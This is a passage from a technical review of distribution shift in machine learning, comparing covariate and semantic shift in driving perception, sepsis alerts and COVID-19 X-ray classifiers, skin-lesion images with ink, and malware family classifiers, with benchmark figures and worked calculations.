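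The evidence that targeting unknown objects makes a model worse at labelling known classes is weaker. PEBAL, which targets only unknown objects, scored lower than standard training on known classes by just 1.3 points on ACDC-POC and 0.4 on MUAD.

Combining the two kinds of training gives better evidence that the shifts interact. On ACDC-POC, training with image alterations alone raised mIoU from 46.89 to 48.60, but adding detection training lowered it to 46.76. On MUAD, the combination scored 1.6 points below standard training. With Mask2Former, a different segmentation network, the combination outperformed Mask2Anomaly, an existing detector, on both tasks on ACDC-POC. On MUAD, it improved mIoU, but its AP was only 25.43, compared with 39.32 for Mask2Anomaly.

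Gao and colleagues' method had the best score in every column of the table except mIoU on MUAD, where RobustNet scored higher. On known classes, the method's mIoU was higher than RPL's at night (35.4 versus 24.4) but lower in fog (69.1 versus 71.2).

Another experiment compared ways of generating the training images, using Mask2Former and RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 real photographs of animals, rocks and other obstacles. Images with only unknown objects gave an AP of 83.66. A mixture in which each image had one shift or the other gave 87.64, adding both shifts to the same image in two steps gave 89.08, and generating both in one step gave 90.17. Most of the benefit came from including both shifts in the training data. Putting them in the same image added another 1.4 to 2.5 points, which is a small difference on 60 photographs.

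The benefit of the images also depends on the training method. When Gao and colleagues trained Mask2Anomaly on their images using the model's original method, AP on RoadAnomaly rose from 79.70 to 85.47, but FPR@95 worsened from 13.45 to 22.38. Their own two-stage training lowered FPR@95 to 7.54.

The detector learned from generated objects, and ACDC-POC also contains generated objects, so the detector might partly be recognising traces of the generator. Its good results on RoadAnomaly's real photographs are evidence against this. But RoadAnomaly has no labels for known classes, so none of these test sets combines real weather, real unknown objects and labels for both tasks.

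### Later tests on roads

Xia and colleagues collected 468 real images containing unknown objects, 250 in clear weather and 218 in rain, snow, fog, darkness and other adverse conditions. RPL's area under the precision–recall curve, a measure almost identical to AP, was 65.42 in clear weather and 49.67 in adverse weather. Its FPR@95 rose from 43.60 to 61.42. RPL and Mask2Anomaly performed fairly well in fog, frost and night but much worse in rain, blizzards and sandstorms. Xia and colleagues' own training method helped, but Mask2Anomaly trained this way still scored 72.85 in clear weather and 52.34 in adverse weather.

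The photographs taken in snow show different objects and places from those taken in sunshine, so some of the gap may come from more difficult objects or unfamiliar landscapes, such as deserts and polar regions.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ClimaOoD*, generated street scenes in different weather with 93 types of unknown object and found much smaller gaps. RPL's AP on city streets was 74.00 in clear weather and 72.00 in adverse weather. According to the introduction, FPR@95 rises on average from 7.8% to 11.0%, but in the detailed results no detector's rate rises by more than 2 points in any type of scene. The generated bad weather may be milder than real bad weather, or the effect of weather may be overstated in Xia and colleagues' results because their photographs were unmatched. Photographing the same object in the same place in different weather would help to settle this.

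*DriveOSS* (2026) studies the problem in three-dimensional perception, using 52 real driving scenes recorded in clear, cloudy, rainy, snowy and night-time conditions. Unknown objects, which appear only in the validation and test scenes, remain a major challenge for current systems.

### One alarm for both shifts

A monitor can also check the whole image before segmentation. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) looks for both covariate and semantic shift with a single score. It uses vision foundation models, which are large image models trained on broad data, to turn each image into a list of numbers called features. A density model is fitted to the features of the ordinary training images. A new image with a low density under this model is unlike the training data and triggers an alarm. The method needs no access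 to the driving system's own network and no examples of unusual images to fit the density model, though a few help to set the alarm threshold.

The researchers compared four families of foundation models and five ways of scoring similarity or density. The best combination used Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions, with a normalising flow. The flow is an invertible neural network that maps the features onto a standard bell-shaped distribution, which makes it possible to calculate the density of any image. The table gives the combination's FPR@95, here the share of unusual images that the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of ordinary ones.

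| Test images | Shift | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards on the road | Semantic | 16% |
| Objects painted into Cityscapes images | Semantic | 2% |
| Light artificial fog | Covariate | 36% |
| Dense artificial fog | Covariate | 0% |
| Real rain | Covariate | 35% |
| Real obstacles on varied roads | Both | 0% |
| Indian roads | Both | 0% |

Keser and colleagues expected the near-perfect results on joint shift, because two shifts move an image further from the training data than one does. Another explanation is that the images with both shifts come from different cameras and countries, which might cause the detector to flag them even without an unknown object. A test on the same roads in the same weather, but without unknown objects, would distinguish between the two explanations.

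The alarm can tell an operator that something is wrong without identifying the cause, which is a strength when the safe response is the same in either case, such as slowing down. Choosing what to do next requires more information. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) note that a system facing covariate shift may be able to clean up the image or switch to a backup sensor. For an object outside the system's classes, they advise against any recovery that depends on getting a better prediction. The single alarm doesn't distinguish these situations or locate an unknown object.

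The monitor can also reject too many images to be used for deciding when a car should stop. At the threshold in the table, it accepts practically no Indian images, so a car that stopped at every alarm could not drive in India. The density score is more useful. When Keser and colleagues kept only the quarter of Indian images most similar to the training data, a segmentation model's mIoU rose from 43.58 to 49.38. This shows that the score is related to errors, but the improvement came from discarding three quarters of the images.

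Other scores give some information about the kind of shift. GradNorm, an existing detector based on the network's gradients, had an AUROC of 98% for dense artificial fog but 45%, slightly below chance, for painted-in objects. Gao, Yan and He designed their system to use two signals. It estimates from statistics of the whole image whether the setting has changed, then looks for new objects pixel by pixel. This works best when covariate shift affects the whole image and semantic shift only part of it, so it is less suited to covariate shifts that affect only part of the image, such as a known car in an unusual colour.

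### Traffic signs in bad weather

Traffic signs are the standard example of joint shift, but experiments on them have mostly varied one thing at a time. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (Temel, Chen and AlRegib, 2019) studies how difficult viewing conditions affect detection. *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (2024) tests sign recognition across countries, but all five of its datasets were collected in sunny weather, and it leaves rain, fog and snow to future work.

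*Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers signs from more than 60 countries and eleven weather categories. Its system missed 0.52% of signs in clear weather and 0.27% in heavy snow. The paper attributes the lower rate in snow to slower driving, which gives the camera more frames of each sign. These figures measure only detection, so they do not show how well a system handles an unfamiliar type of sign in snow.

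Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) come closest to a joint test of covariate and semantic shift in *Beyond Benchmarks*. They trained a recognition system on 41 classes of Indian signs and ran it on four videos. Its accuracy was 75.33% in dense city traffic at night, 68.64% in rain, 62.10% on dark rural roads and 37.05% on a fourth video with unfamiliar signs. The system still located the unfamiliar signs about as well as signs in rain or darkness, but often gave them a wrong label with high confidence. The fourth video mixes sign types outside the 41 classes with known types in unusual shapes, materials or lettering, so the single accuracy figure covers both semantic and covariate shift.

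One feature of the system, meant to handle covariate shift, could make semantic shift harder to detect. To stop labels from flickering in rain or glare, the system locks a label once enough recent frames agree on it with high confidence. It then ignores frames in which the classifier outputs "unknown", and only a different known class with clearly higher confidence can replace the label. In the rain video, this helped keep correct labels in place. But if the system locks a wrong label onto a new type of sign, later "unknown" outputs cannot remove it. Mishra and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

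None of these four studies reports results for new signs in both good and bad weather, so the standard example of joint shift still lacks a direct test. Such a test would use video of known and new signs along the same route, in clear weather and in fog. The existing videos can't replace it because they differ in location and in the number and size of signs, as well as in weather and novelty.

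## Medical models, COVID-19 and ink on skin images

Researchers could choose which shift to add to an image in the street-scene experiments, but hospitals could not control the shifts they faced in early 2020. COVID-19 was missing from the training data of existing models, and within weeks it also changed which patients were in hospital and how clinicians treated them.

### Sepsis alerts in early 2020

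Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, software from the health-records company Epic Systems, gives each hospital patient a risk score and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They aligned the data by the date of the first COVID-19 case, applied the same threshold everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

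| Week relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Wong and colleagues accept this as an explanation for the higher share of patients with alerts, but the missing patients can't fully account for it. Even if none of them would have triggered an alert, the original 953 daily alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would make 14%, not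 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have another cause.

The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses were reporting too many of them. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chairs the committee that made the decision, call the alerts spurious and give two reasons. The pandemic had changed the patients' demographics, a change in P(X), and had "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis", a change in P(Y|X). A fever that would have suggested a bacterial infection in 2019 could easily be COVID-19 in 2020.

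Wong and colleagues are more cautious about calling the alerts wrong. They did not measure accuracy, and they point out that more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. An alert for such a patient may have been warranted. But hospitals had mostly designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, so even a warranted alert could lead staff towards unsuitable treatment.

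It is also unclear whether COVID-19 was a semantic shift for this model, which only estimates the risk of sepsis. Some COVID-19 patients have sepsis if the term covers severe reactions to any infection, but most don't if it means bacterial sepsis. In both cases every patient fits one of the two existing labels, sepsis or no sepsis, so COVID-19 was not a semantic shift under the label-set definition, even though the disease was new to medicine.

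### Three explanations for the same alerts

Changes in clinical practice could have raised the scores too. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of Epic's model using only data from before patients with sepsis received tests or treatment. The model's accuracy was no better than chance. It apparently relies on signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, such as an order for a blood test.

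Other clinical models have the same weakness. In the *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson and colleagues cite research in which, for up to 86% of tests, the timing of a laboratory order mattered more to a predictive model than the result. They warn that routine orders from a standard set may inflate risk scores. If doctors in March 2020 began ordering the same blood tests for everyone with a fever, the scores could have risen without any change in the patients.

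A model's alert rate can depend on how recently patients were admitted as well as how sick they are. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that in the first two hours of a hospital stay, 13.6% of a sepsis model's predictions reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7–2.9% later. If the share of new arrivals among a hospital's patients rose, such a model would therefore produce more alerts, even if nobody was sicker than before.

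The figures below are made up but close to the real ones three weeks after the first case. Each row has 1,300 alerts among 6,500 patients. Ordinary patients trigger alerts at a rate of 15%, because the quarter who are severely ill trigger them at a rate of 30% and the rest at 10%.

| Explanation | Patients and alert rates | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| New disease | 5,200 ordinary patients at 15%, 1,300 with COVID-19 at 40% | 780 + 520 = 1,300 |
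| Sicker patients | 3,250 severely ill at 30%, 3,250 others at 10% | 975 + 325 = 1,300 |
| More testing | 6,500 ordinary patients, whose rate rises from 15% to 20% | 1,300 |

A hospital that saw only the alerts could not tell which row applied, yet each row needs a different response. In the first, engineers need to retrain the model on patients with the new disease. In the second, the alerts may be right, and the hospital needs more staff to answer them. In the third, engineers should stop the model from treating a routine test as a sign of danger. Finlayson and colleagues likewise advise that after a new disease appears, the remedy should depend on the specific cause of the problem.

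Other records would help separate the three changes. Staff could compare alerts for patients with and without a positive COVID-19 test, or check whether scores rose right after routine orders. Comparing the weeks before and after the first case does not help, because the pandemic started all three changes at about the same time. Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients with alerts generally rose in larger hospitals and varied more among smaller ones, but they did not break the alerts down by cause.

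The model was also weak to begin with. According to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, an independent validation found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, meaning that the model detected a third of sepsis cases and about seven in eight of its alerts were false. With a model this inaccurate, the evidence of a shift is the sudden increase in alerts rather than the fact that many were false.

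Michigan's response worked regardless of the cause, as did Waymo's decision to keep its cars away from roads that might flood. But the hospital also lost any correct alerts the model would have raised.

### A new disease from different hospitals

The lasting remedy for semantic shift is to collect examples of the new class and retrain the model. In 2020, researchers did this for COVID-19 with chest X-rays and reported very accurate classifiers. But their COVID-19 X-rays came from different sources than their other X-rays.

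DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt these classifiers to find out what they had learned. They assembled their first dataset in the usual way, taking images without COVID-19 from one US hospital and images with COVID-19 from figures in scientific papers and other online sources.

| | US hospital | Papers and websites |
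|---|---|---|
| Without COVID-19 | 112,120 images | None |
| With COVID-19 | None | 408 images |

Because the two cells are empty, every systematic difference between the sources, such as the machine, the patient's position or the lettering on the image, predicts the disease perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues call this worst-case confounding. If D records which source an image came from and Y whether the patient has COVID-19, then D = Y for every training image, so P(Y|X) and P(D|X) are the same function on the training data. Training therefore favours a classifier that identifies the source, because it makes no training errors. A classifier that uses only the appearance of the lungs makes some, since an infected patient's X-ray may show no sign of the disease.

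All the images in the second dataset came from the Valencia region of Spain, which made it look safer. But the images without COVID-19 came from a single hospital, while those with it came from several, and the two groups dated from different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues trained classifiers on each dataset and tested them on both. On new images from the sources used in training, the AUROC for telling COVID-19 images from the others was above 99% for both datasets. On images from the dataset not used in training, it fell to 76% for classifiers trained on one dataset and 70% for those trained on the other, so they lost about half or more of their advantage over chance.

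To see what the classifiers relied on, the researchers mapped which pixels influenced each prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also image corners and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The researchers then swapped these letters between an image with COVID-19 and one without. In the image without the disease, the predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about 50%. In the COVID-19 image, the probability fell only from almost 100% to 99%. Both changes were much larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. This is a single pair of images, but it shows that a classifier can respond strongly to a letter unrelated to the lungs.

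DeGrave and colleagues also considered whether the meaning of the label had changed, which would be a change in P(Y|X). Images in scientific papers probably show visible signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. When the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the drop in performance remained, which ruled out this explanation. A hospital running such a classifier on unlabelled images could not have made this check, because it requires radiologists' reports.

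Domain adaptation, the usual way to handle a change of hospital, fails here. Its methods often look for features that don't reveal which source an image came from. When the source and the disease coincide perfectly, any feature that indicates the disease also indicates the source, so the method would remove the signs of disease along with the hospital's marks.

Testing at another hospital is not a complete safeguard either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new sites too. If either feature is related to COVID-19 at both the training and test hospitals, a classifier can use it and still pass the external test. They conclude that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from signs of disease.

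The best remedy is to collect images for the combinations of institution and disease status that are missing from the data. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every participating institution collect images both with and without the disease. This is hard at the start of an outbreak, when the new disease may be present in only a few places.

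Researchers can also check a dataset for particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one irrelevant property, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut, but the method covers only the properties that researchers choose to test. COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, had shortcuts in sharpness and contrast, while three collections curated by medical professionals had neither.

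These are laboratory findings, and there is little sign that the classifiers harmed patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of the classifiers was probably "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors diagnose COVID-19 with laboratory tests. Confounding also occurs with familiar conditions. The supplement by Finlayson and colleagues describes a hip-fracture model that depended heavily on the scanner model and the date of the X-ray order. Its performance dropped significantly when researchers compared patients matched on these factors.

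### Red ink and black ink

Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion, and the ink appears in the photograph. The same supplement cites a test of a commercial melanoma classifier on lesions photographed before and after marking. Its specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly identifies, differed by up to 40% depending on the marker. Ink does not change the diagnosis, so this is covariate shift. A detector that flagged the inked images could at least send them to a doctor.

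Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detection methods on this kind of problem in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained classifiers to label skin lesions malignant or benign, using only images without ink, rulers or colour charts. They tested whether the detectors flagged images that contained ink or charts. Across three public datasets, including one of industrial parts, they annotated 11,355 images by the colour of the unfamiliar object.

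Anthony and colleagues found that most methods were better at detecting objects whose colour resembled that of the lesions. This contradicts the usual assumption that unfamiliar inputs become harder to detect as they look more like the training data. The researchers named the effect after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

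Their main example is the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. In simplified form it is

D²(x) = Σ_k (z_k − μ_k)² / λ_k

Here z_k is the image's position along the k-th direction in feature space, μ_k is the training average and λ_k is the variance of the training images in that direction. A deviation of 6 along a direction with variance 36 adds 1 to the score, while a deviation of 3 along a direction with variance 1 adds 9. Anthony and colleagues found that colour differences tended to lie along high-variance directions, so even a large change of colour may add little to the score. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several methods, but not all.

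The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. The gap is smaller when black is grouped with the other dissimilar colours, with an AUROC of 77% for red ink and 64% for green, purple and black ink together. Only 22 images had red ink alone, compared with 839 for black, so a single red-ink image can move the red figure by up to 4.5 points. The researchers also chose the best network layer separately for each type of object. An operator who doesn't know which objects will appear cannot do this. With some other layers, red ink was no easier to detect than black or purple.

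Photographs with red ink may differ from the others in more than colour. To rule out this kind of bias, Anthony and colleagues made copies of images with the colour charts recoloured, but they did not recolour the ink. Changing red, orange and yellow charts to black lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC from 96.7% to 93.8%. Giving the other charts the average colour of a lesion raised it from 95.4% to 96.1%. These results confirm that colour affects detection, but suggest a much smaller effect than the headline figure for ink.

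A test on chest X-rays gives better evidence that the effect depends on what the classifier has learned to look at. The classifiers had to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright. Detectors found small bright squares more easily than dark ones, but when the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images, dark squares became easier to find. On the skin images, AUROC fell for dissimilar colours by an average of 7.1 points for methods that use the network's internal features and 1.5 points for those that mainly use its output.

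The study also treats ink on skin as covariate shift, because the lesion is still malignant or benign, but treats ink on pills and metal nuts as semantic shift, because those classifiers sort objects by type of defect and ink is not one of their labels. The kind of shift depends on the label set, as with the cones on the freeway.

### Covariate shifts that a model should reject

Anthony and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't try to cope with every covariate shift. Some shifts hide or distort what a diagnosis depends on, which makes the task ill-posed even though the possible labels are the same. A classifier may still give the right answer with high confidence, but only by luck. They want a detector to flag images with these shifts so that nobody relies on the classifier's predictions for them.

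They attribute the opposing view to earlier work on full-spectrum detection and domain generalisation. On that view, a model should generalise to all covariate-shifted inputs, and detectors should flag only new classes. This has practical appeal because a patient with ink on her skin still needs a diagnosis, and if a dermatologist can read the photograph, a good classifier should be able to as well. A detector that rejects every inked image gives the doctor more work and removes the incentive to build a better classifier.

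The definition of covariate shift doesn't determine whether a model should reject an image, because it does not require X to contain enough information for a diagnosis. If ink covers a lesion completely, the lesion is still either malignant or benign, but even the best possible classifier can do little more than output the overall rate of malignancy. Ink in the corner of the image removes no information about the lesion. Suppose a hospital considers a wrong diagnosis five times as bad as rejecting an image and sending it to a doctor. It should then reject any image for which the chance of error exceeds 20%, so it might reject the image of the covered lesion and accept the other, although both have undergone covariate shift.

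Anthony and colleagues recognise that covariate shifts range from harmless to disabling, with no agreed boundary. To show that their images matter, they report that classification accuracy fell by 20 points with purple ink and 9 points with black. These drops show that their classifiers were unreliable on inked images, but not that the task was ill-posed. A classifier trained on inked images, or a dermatologist, might have read the same photographs correctly. Testing either would help to distinguish images nobody can read from images this classifier hasn't learned to read.

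For a hospital using the current classifier, rejection is the safer choice in both cases. A later classifier could accept the readable images. But rejection only works if the detector flags images with ink, and the Mahalanobis score often misses them. At a threshold that rejects 20% of the clean skin images, it accepts 64% of the images with green, purple or black ink.

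## Malware classifiers and the line between a variant and a new family

Analysts group malicious programs, or malware, into families that share code or behaviour, and often draw the boundaries between families after the programs have begun to circulate. A skin lesion, by contrast, is already malignant or benign before anyone photographs it, and a biopsy can determine which.

A malware classifier can be a detector, which sorts programs into malicious and harmless, or a family classifier, which identifies the family a malicious program belongs to. Both first turn the program into a list of features. For an Android app, these might record the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. For a Windows program, they include byte frequencies and imported libraries.

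The features drift because malware authors fix bugs and add functions, and because compilers and software libraries change. According to *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), Jiang and colleagues (2024) treat changes within known families as covariate shift and the arrival of unseen families as semantic shift. But a new family can descend from an older one, as the banking malware Godfather does from Cerberus (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, *AndroTruth*, 2025). A new family can therefore resemble a known one more closely than some of the known family's own variants do.

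The kind of shift depends on the label set. A new family is semantic shift for a family classifier, but a malware detector already has the correct label for it, "malicious". In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) describe a new family whose features are indistinguishable from those of harmless apps. For a malware detector, such a family changes P(Y|X) without adding a class.

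### How CADE looks for new families

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) designed CADE mainly to find new classes, which they distinguish from what they call in-class evolution. They argue that a classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether a program belongs to a new class, because the probabilities add up to one over the known families, so a program from outside those families can still get a high probability for one of them. CADE instead learns a distance between programs.

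A neural network called an encoder compresses each program's features, 1,340 of them in the Android test, into seven numbers. A second network tries to reconstruct the original features from these, which forces the encoder to preserve information. For each pair of training programs at distance d, the training also adds a contrastive loss:

(1 − y) · d² + y · max(0, m − d)²

Here y is 0 if the programs belong to the same family and 1 if they don't, and m is a chosen margin. With m = 10, two programs from the same family that are 3 apart add 9 to the loss. Two from different families add 36 if they are 4 apart and nothing if they are 12 apart. Training therefore pulls each family into a tight group and pushes the groups apart.

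CADE then finds the centre of each family. For a new program at distance d_i from the centre of family i, it computes

A_i = |d_i − median_i| / MAD_i

where median_i is the median distance of the family's training programs from their centre. MAD_i, the median absolute deviation, measures how much those distances vary. CADE flags a program if A_i exceeds 3.5 for every family. In a family with a median of 1 and a MAD of 0.2, a program at distance 1.5 scores 2.5 and fits, but one at distance 2 scores 5 and does not. In a looser family with a MAD of 0.5, the program at distance 2 would score 2 and fit. The formula has an odd side effect, since a program exactly at the centre of the tighter family also scores 5. CADE ranks programs by their distance from the nearest centre so that analysts can start with the most unusual.

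Yang and colleagues ran their main test on 3,317 programs from eight families in Drebin, a collection of Android malware from 2010 to 2012. They held out one family at a time, trained on the older 80% of the other programs, and tested on the newer 20% together with the held-out family. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of inspected programs that belong to the new family) and recall (the share of the new family found). CADE averaged 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Transcend, an earlier rejection system, and 0.72 for an encoder trained without the contrastive loss. These averages use the best F1 at any stopping point on each ranked list, and an analyst who doesn't know the true families can't tell where that point is.

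Most of CADE's false alarms were variants of known families. When Yang and colleagues held out the family FakeInstaller, the split by date left few training examples of GingerMaster and Plankton, and CADE flagged many later programs from both. In a test on Windows malware from 395 families, the F1 score fell from 0.97 with five known families to 0.87 with fifteen. The researchers found that some variants of known families had drifted further than programs from new families, so no distance threshold could separate the two.

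*Addressing malware family concept drift with triplet autoencoder* (2025) reports a much lower average F1 score, 0.62, for CADE on the same eight families. The score was 0.86 when the held-out family had 925 programs but 0.38 when it had 132. If CADE caught every new program, it must also have flagged between 63% and 77% of the known programs in seven of the eight trials to get these scores. The original scores may be higher because Yang and colleagues chose the best cut-off with hindsight.

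### Testing variants and new families separately

Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2026) tested the two shifts separately in *FARM*. Their system also uses labelled programs to learn a distance measure, but it allows several clusters per family. They trained it on early programs from eight Windows malware families, then tested it on 500 later programs from each of those families and 500 from each of eight new ones.

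| Test programs | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Later versions of known families, all eight | 32% |
| Hotbar | 2% |
| Upatre | 72% |
| New families, all eight | 84% |
| Vobfus | 20% |
| WannaCry | almost 100% |

On average, the system flagged new families far more often than variants. But it flagged later versions of upatre, a known family, more than three times as often as it flagged vobfus, a new one. And when new families are rare, most alarms can still come from known ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 programs come from new families and the rest are later versions of known ones. At the average rates, the system would flag 42 of the new programs and 303 of the others, so only 12% of its alarms would concern new families.

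Guldemir and colleagues suspected that vobfus looked familiar because it overlaps in function with two known families, fareit and zbot. They retrained the system without fareit, without zbot and without both. In plots of the learned distances, vobfus overlapped with whichever related family remained and formed a separate group only when both were removed. A detector's ability to recognise a new family therefore depends on which other families it has learned.

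### Rejecting unreliable predictions

Transcendent, the system that Barbero and colleagues built on Transcend, estimates whether a prediction is reliable. It starts with a nonconformity measure, a number for how unlike earlier examples of the predicted class a program is. It then computes

p = (earlier examples at least as unusual as the new program) / (all earlier examples of the class)

If 6 of 200 earlier examples are at least as unusual, p is 0.03. When p falls below a threshold set for that class, the system rejects the prediction, and an analyst can examine the program.

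The method borrows from conformal prediction, a statistical theory that guarantees a chosen level of accuracy under two assumptions: the order of the examples carries no information, and every new example belongs to a known class. Drift violates the first, and a new family violates the second. A low p suggests that at least one assumption has failed, but doesn't show which. Barbero and colleagues define covariate shift, label shift and concept shift separately, then call them all "concept drift" because it is hard to work out how much error each causes.

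This difference in aim complicates the comparison between CADE and Transcend. Yang and colleagues counted every flagged variant as a false alarm, even if the classifier would have assigned it to the wrong family. They also used the classifier's own probabilities as Transcend's nonconformity measure, although Barbero and colleagues stress that Transcend depends on a good measure. Some of CADE's lead may come from these choices.

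The results of Guldemir and colleagues depend heavily on how they are scored. Their system flagged 1,277 variants and 3,366 programs from new families, though it had identified the right family for 690 of those variants. It also accepted 157 variants but assigned them to the wrong family. The table scores the same decisions against three targets.

| What the system should flag | Flags that are correct | Targets flagged |
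|---|---|---|
| New families | 72% | 84% |
| Programs it would assign to the wrong family | 85% | 83% |
| Any shifted program | 100% | 58% |

The 100% is automatic because every program in this combined test had shifted. The table leaves out ordinary programs from the training period. Including them would lower precision on all three targets.

### Family names that change later

All these scores depend on the family labels being correct. Yang and colleagues left the family Opfake out of their Android test because antivirus engines strongly disagreed about which programs belonged to it and which to FakeInstaller. This made the benchmark's labels more reliable, but it also removed a case where a variant is especially hard to tell from a new family.

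Manual analysis gives the most reliable labels, but according to *MOTIF* (2021) it quickly becomes impractical for large collections. Most datasets rely on antivirus engines instead. Bai and colleagues checked such labels against published expert reports on 8,172 Android programs from 187 families. Labels from one engine, Kaspersky, conflicted with the experts on 55% of the programs it assigned to a family. For ClarAVy, a tool that combines the results of many engines, the figure was 37%. Two tools could also agree on a label that conflicted with the experts. Of the programs that both ClarAVy and a similar tool, AVClass2, assigned to a family, 25% got the same name from both tools but a different one from the experts.

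In some of these conflicts, vendors agree on which programs are variants of each other and only name the group differently. Bai and colleagues trained classifiers on the 2,662 programs, about a third of the dataset, whose ClarAVy labels had a confidence of at least 0.6. These classifiers grouped programs almost as well as classifiers trained on expert labels, but were much worse at giving each group its expert name.

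Other conflicts change the kind of shift. ClarAVy labelled 145 programs as Cerberus that experts had labelled as Godfather. For a classifier trained on Cerberus but not Godfather, these programs are semantic shift by the experts' labels and covariate shift by ClarAVy's. An OOD detector that accepts all 145 as Cerberus has made 145 errors by the experts' labels and none by ClarAVy's. *Beyond Labeling* (2019) found a similar mismatch between two labelling schemes, where a family in one corresponded on average to 4.2 labels in the other, some of which could be read as its sub-families.

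The ancestry of a program's code is a matter of fact, and careful analysis would show that Godfather came from Cerberus, but it would not show how much change makes a new family. Experts also disagree about which family a program belongs to. A Kaspersky report assigns one program to Youzicheng, while an IBM report assigns it to Cookiethief. Bai and colleagues could not tell which was right and dropped the program.

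Expert labels can take a long time to appear. Only 11% of the programs appeared in a public expert report within 30 days of their first upload to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, and 28% took more than a year. Vendors may have identified some of them privately much earlier. Labels can also change. When researchers rescanned the Drebin collection, about 19% of the family names differed from the original ones. Image datasets have vague classes too, but people don't redraw the line between dogs and foxes after the photographs arrive. When a program arrives, there may be no agreement on whether it is a variant or a new family, and any later answer may change.

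### How fast classifiers decay

For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with no data for 2015. They trained malware detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on later years. The table gives the results for LightGBM, a method based on decision trees.

| Test period | F1 score | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
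| 2013–2014 | 97.5% | 2% | 3% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 51% | 2% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64% | 1% |

The F1 score exaggerates the decline in the final years, when the dataset contains very little malware. For 2025, the dataset has 23 malicious apps and 44,640 harmless ones. A detector that caught all 23 and flagged 1.3% of the harmless apps, the average rate for 2018–2025, would raise about 580 false alarms and have an F1 score of 7%. The share of malware missed, which doesn't depend on this imbalance, still rose from 2% to 64%.

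Haque and colleagues count the new and existing families in each year. They also measure how stable features are within families and find that some families change much more than others. But they do not separate the missed malware into variants of existing families and members of new ones. This omission is common in the field. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) explains that research on drift focuses on how changes affect a model's performance, while research on malware evolution studies the changes themselves.

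The family labels would also make it difficult to separate new variants from new families. Haque and colleagues took their labels from AVClass2, which disagreed with experts on 43% of the programs it named in AndroTruth. It also left 150,604 of their 369,906 malicious apps, or 41%, without a shared family. Verdicts on whether an app is malicious are much more stable. When the researchers checked again, fewer than 1% of the malware labels had changed to harmless.

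In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) do test new families separately, over a much shorter period. They trained a malware detector on 52 weeks of files, mostly Windows programs, and tested it on files from the next 12 weeks. Its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.997 on the full test set, so its performance had barely decayed. The area was 0.899 when the malware came only from 75 families absent from the training data and the harmless files stayed the same. Joyce and colleagues conclude that the detector copes well with new versions of known families but less well with new families.

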